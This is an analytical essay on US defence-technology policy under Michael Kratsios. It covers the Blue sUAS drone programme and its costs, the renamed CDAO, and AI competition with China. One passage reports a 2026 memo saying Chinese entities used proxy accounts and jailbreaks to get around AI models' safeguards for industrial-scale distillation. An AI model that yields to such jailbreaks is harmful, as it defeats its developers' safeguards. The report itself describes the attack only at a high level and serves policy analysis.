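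Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless took the consolidation further. In *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) describes a structure in which Michael leads DIU, DARPA, the CDAO and several other organisations. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasoning but expected "friction" because the boundaries between the offices were unclear. At about the same time, the department published a new AI strategy with seven high-priority projects.

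On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name did not mark a technical advance. The department said existing programmes would continue and announced no change to the office's reporting line, so it presumably still reports to Michael.

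The office now plays a far larger part in military operations than the JAIC did in 2020. It runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence, which Palantir built. But the office has become less open about who its leaders are. Its redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running Maven.

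## Competition with China in defence technology

Kratsios made his fullest case against China's technology companies on 18 August 2020, in recorded remarks to a DARPA electronics conference. DARPA's *2020 Summit Agenda* (2020) allots only ten minutes to Kratsios and two DARPA officials together, then 25 minutes to a conversation between Kratsios and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. News reports of the address record a series of claims with little evidence behind them.

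### The argument

Kratsios had said in the Georgetown speech five days earlier that hostile powers threatened American security "just as much — if not more" through commerce and technology as through military force, according to the report CSET republished. As an example, he accused the Chinese Communist Party of trying to install "compromised" 5G networks in every country it could. A government that bought such a network might expose its communications to Chinese intelligence.

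Vergun (2020) reported in *Official Says US Must Retain Technology Edge In Face Of Threats* that Kratsios told the DARPA audience China was building and deploying some of the most advanced weapons in the world. But Kratsios said the United States still had the best system for innovation, because government, companies and universities worked "in concert" to produce "advances other nations can't even dream of". He claimed that adversaries such as China spent more "time, treasure and talent stealing our ideas" than creating their own.

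"We must protect that innovation," Kratsios said. He also wanted the Pentagon to work more closely with companies and universities, as it had in the 5G tests at military bases. He wanted it to develop new technology with countries that shared American values, and listed microelectronics, hypersonics, quantum computing and AI as subjects for joint research.

The conference was about chips. The United States led the world in designing them, but most manufacturing had moved to Asia, according to Nextgov's *Engineering hurdles to clear ahead of tech 're-shoring'* (2020). Kratsios said the country could not allow "the continued attrition of our manufacturing base". Theft does little to explain that attrition, so chips fit the argument poorly. Ellen Lord, the under secretary for acquisition, had said a month earlier that "we have gotten ourselves into" a vulnerable position by sending American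 designs abroad for production.

Kratsios wanted to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States and to apply "zero trust" to chips. In cybersecurity, zero trust means checking every user and device instead of assuming that anything inside the network is safe. For chips, it means testing whether a component is sound, whichever factory it came from. Testing can catch a chip that someone has tampered with, but it does not protect against a foreign supplier that stops shipping, as domestic manufacturing can.

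### Blue sUAS

On the day of the DARPA address, Kratsios also announced the Blue sUAS (small unmanned aircraft systems) purchase, which put much of the argument into practice. It gave federal agencies approved small drones to buy instead of Chinese ones. Section 848 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020 had banned the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China. DIU's director, Mike Brown, said in Seapower's *Defense Unit Certifies Five Small Commercial UAS for Government Use* (2020) that the country needed an alternative and that Blue sUAS was "a first step".

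The Pentagon awarded $13.4 million to five companies for small drones: Altavian, Parrot, Skydio, Teal and Vantage Robotics. The drones would weigh less than 3 pounds, take at most two minutes to assemble and fly for at least 30 minutes, with a range of at least 3 kilometres. They would cope with rain and dust and carry thermal imaging and high-resolution cameras for day and night, according to Vergun (2020), in *DOD Developing Small, Unmanned Aerial System for Warfighters*.

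The design came from the Army's Short Range Reconnaissance programme, which was developing a drone that a soldier could carry in a rucksack and a small unit could use to scout nearby terrain. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) kept the aircraft and software but offered other radios and ground controllers so that civilian agencies could use the drones too.

The award was small, about 2% of the amount Kratsios announced for 5G tests two months later. The sales channel mattered more, because from September 2020 any federal agency would be able to order the drones through the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government. Brown expected the combined demand to help keep the five suppliers in business.

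Kratsios inherited most of this program. DIU and the Army had already been working on it for 18 months, which puts the start in early 2019, before Congress passed the ban and well over a year before he reached the Pentagon. In the 2024 panel published by Statecraft, he recalled that "we launched this program" to find a way of removing DJI, the dominant Chinese drone maker, from the department, but his part in the launch was to announce it.

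### What "American-made" meant

In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "American-made" drones, but Parrot is a French company. The Pentagon also referred to technology from "U.S. and allied companies" and to five "U.S.-manufactured" models. All three descriptions can be true if a French company builds its drone in the United States. However, "American-made" suggests that the programme would build up American industry, while the ban required only that the drones not come from China.

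Kratsios described Blue sUAS both as a step toward a "trusted UAS domestic industrial base" and as an example of working with "our allies and partners". The Blue sUAS list later moved further towards cooperation with allies and partners. The Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Nebraska Secure Drone Purchase Act* list of approved drones includes two models that qualified through the Pentagon programme and gives their country as Switzerland.

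A company's nationality also does not always show where its products come from. The Department of the Interior, which had the largest federal drone fleet outside the Pentagon, counted 60% of its 853 drones as coming from American companies and 19% from Chinese ones. Yet Interior treated all its drones as non-compliant from fiscal year 2020 to 2022, according to GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024).

### Cost and performance

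The Interior Department was the first big civilian test of the Blue sUAS programme. In January 2020, its secretary, David Bernhardt, grounded the department's drones except for emergencies. After the Pentagon launched Blue sUAS, he let bureaus resume buying drones for routine work if they chose from the Pentagon's list, according to FedScoop's *Interior resumes buying nonemergency drones, if they’re Pentagon-approved*.

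A memo that Interior Department officials wrote for the incoming Biden administration in January 2021 said that buying only drones from the list cut the department's sensor capabilities by 95% and met about 20% of its mission needs. The drones cost 8 to 14 times as much as the ones the department had been using, according to DroneLife, which summarized a Financial Times report on the memo. The department's *DOI UAS Program Myths vs. Facts*, written after the change of administration, said they cost up to 10 times as much and that only one supplier had shown it had a product ready to sell widely.

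Interior's figures warrant some caution because it was defending its own fleet. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) heard similar complaints from four Interior bureaus. Officials said that compliant drones cost more and sometimes could not do the job, and that the bureaus could not fully replace ageing aircraft. The Bureau of Land Management and the National Park Service had too few drones to manage and prevent wildfires and had shifted some of the work to helicopters, which are riskier and more expensive.

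Interior also disputed the security case. It said it had no documented instance of compromised drone data, that its drones never connected to the department's network, and that the Pentagon had never given it a written report of a breach. It argued that a ban based on country of origin could reduce security by giving drones from everywhere else a "free-pass". This objection applies less to Blue sUAS, because the Pentagon also assesses the cybersecurity of the drones it lists. Interior accepted that the programme might make sense for the military. An enemy who could see a drone's data might learn where a patrol was, but most of Interior's data was public information about public land.

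On industrial policy, Interior was probably right that there were too few federal buyers. The department's fleet made up about 0.15% of the commercial drones flying in the United States, and it estimated that American manufacturers would need five to ten years and heavy government investment to compete. A trade association, AUVSI, told Breaking Defense in July 2025 that the Pentagon had bought only about 4,000 drones the year before, while Ukraine had bought an estimated two million from its own manufacturers.

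### The drone programme in 2026

The Blue UAS list continued after the purchase that began it. By November 2025 it had more than 39 drone systems and 165 components, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU’s Blue UAS List To Transition to DCMA* (2025). In December 2025, DIU transferred the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's contractors. By early 2026 it had more than 50 drones from over 30 manufacturers, according to DroneXL.

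The list, now called the Blue List, has three parts (Bennet, 2026, *DCMA Official Highlights Expedited Blue List Onboarding for Unmanned Systems Vendors*). One covers drones that agencies can buy and fly, another covers drones that military partners or competitions have brought in, and the third covers approved components and software. A manufacturer submits a checklist and hires an outside assessor, who checks the product against the law and files a report. In *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026), one supplier's programme manager says that a listing "increases sales volume". The article is the agency's own publicity, but the claim is plausible. According to DroneXL, federal and state grants increasingly require or favour listed drones, which extends the list's influence to police and fire departments.

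The Pentagon now plans to order about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second competition in its Drone Dominance Program, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. But Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that parts shortages were delaying deliveries from the winners of the first. Trae Stephens had described the underlying problem on the 2024 panel, saying that when he started a consumer hardware company, he found that some components were unavailable outside China at any price.

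The government now restricts other buyers' drones as well as its own. The Federal Communications Commission bans foreign-produced drones and components, though in July 2026 it extended two exceptions until January 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*). In August Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100% on foreign drones and parts (Hill, 2026, *US apply UAS tariffs amid fear of foreign dependency*). Both measures apply to countries other than China, so they are in tension with the cooperation with allies that Kratsios praised in 2020. Police departments face the same problem Interior did. Diaz (2026) reported in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* that the restrictions were raising costs for forces that rely on cheap, high-quality Chinese models.

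### Whether China mainly copies

Kratsios's later statements are hard to reconcile with his 2020 description of China. In September 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had held "a comfortable lead in AI" in 2020 but that the gap had "begun to close significantly" by 2024 (Kratsios 2025). He repeated this to a House committee in January 2026 (Kratsios 2026). His written statement to the Senate gave no measure of the lead, and his comparison period favours his own side because it runs from the last year of Trump's first term to the last year of Biden's.

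He described the trend as continuing after Biden's presidency. In a 2025 interview with Fox News, he spoke of the "velocity of innovation" from China and said that the speed at which it was catching up was "actually accelerating". He cited the Chinese AI model DeepSeek as evidence. In July 2026 he told a House committee that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He asked for reforms to federal research, including stronger links between discovery and manufacturing, whereas in 2020 he had presented American government, industry and universities as already working together.

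Copying can also help a follower catch up quickly. In April 2026 Kratsios signed a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). The memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that hid who was querying the models, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*).

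The government's response was modest at first. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo committed the administration to sharing information and coordinating defences. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that went further and would authorize sanctions.

Other evidence points to real Chinese innovation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete differently from American ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it the best model of this kind. Moonshot may have learned from closed American models, but it still had to build a system better than every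 other open one. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said in June that the American lead was only six to nine months.

Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it explains how China stays close to the United States better than it explains why China is ahead in any area. The claim that Chinese companies take valuable American technology has held up well. Reports of the 2020 address gave no figures to support the broader claim that China puts more effort into stealing than into creating, and Kratsios has since described China as doing a great deal of both.

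### Huawei and the case for exporting AI

Before and during his Pentagon service, Kratsios tried to persuade allied governments to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He told the 2024 panel that American officials were "literally begging them to rip it out". When the officials presented detailed intelligence on the risks, the allies asked what to buy instead. "There was no U.S. alternative," he said, so the Americans recommended the Finnish company Nokia or the Swedish company Ericsson and offered vague help with the cost. He called these conversations embarrassing.

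The episode supports his 2020 view that warnings about Chinese technology need to come with a trusted alternative. It counts against his confidence that no other country could match American innovation, because the United States had no leading domestic supplier of 5G equipment to offer.

By July 2025 he was stressing a different cause. He told the CSIS audience that Western equipment had seemed better than Huawei's, at least early on, but that countries still would not buy it because Washington could not offer an attractive package. This is compatible with his earlier account, since the better equipment was European, but it led him to a different remedy, financing and salesmanship. He argued that technology ministers do not want to choose separate suppliers for chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and that the United States should sell all of these as one "stack". Loans would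 come from the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, which had mostly supported physical goods and infrastructure such as aircraft and ports.

Kratsios thought the stakes were higher in AI than in telecoms. He expected governments to feed tax and health records into AI models to run public services, and he considered it "a really, really big problem" if those models came from an adversary. This extends his 2020 claim about compromised 5G networks to AI, where he told CSIS that America now had the best products. Huawei has meanwhile moved into AI chips and cloud services, as Kharon noted in its account of the talk.

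Trump signed an executive order on AI exports on 23 July 2025. In January 2026, Kratsios told the House that a request for proposals would go to companies soon and that the formal launch was some months away. Gregory Allen had asked him at CSIS why American companies needed the help when foreign customers were already eager to buy. Kratsios answered that packages would make buying simpler and public lenders would make it affordable. This argument applies better to poorer countries than to rich ones, which can hire people to compare suppliers.

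Selling AI widely also makes it harder to keep from China. On the 2024 panel, Kratsios called export controls "leaky" and mentioned a report that the Chinese company iFlytek had trained models on advanced American chips through a US cloud provider. A year later he was more relaxed about smuggling, arguing that large AI machines weigh tons and that inspectors can count them, although Allen pointed to a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips that year. Kratsios was more concerned about Chinese companies renting foreign data centres for large training runs, and he wanted the operators to check who their customers were.

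Buyers may also apply his reasoning to the United States, since a government that fears putting its citizens' records into a Chinese model has some reason to hesitate over an American one. Kratsios told the House in January 2026 that the packages would be modular and would help countries build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". This would give buyers some control but still leave them dependent on American suppliers.
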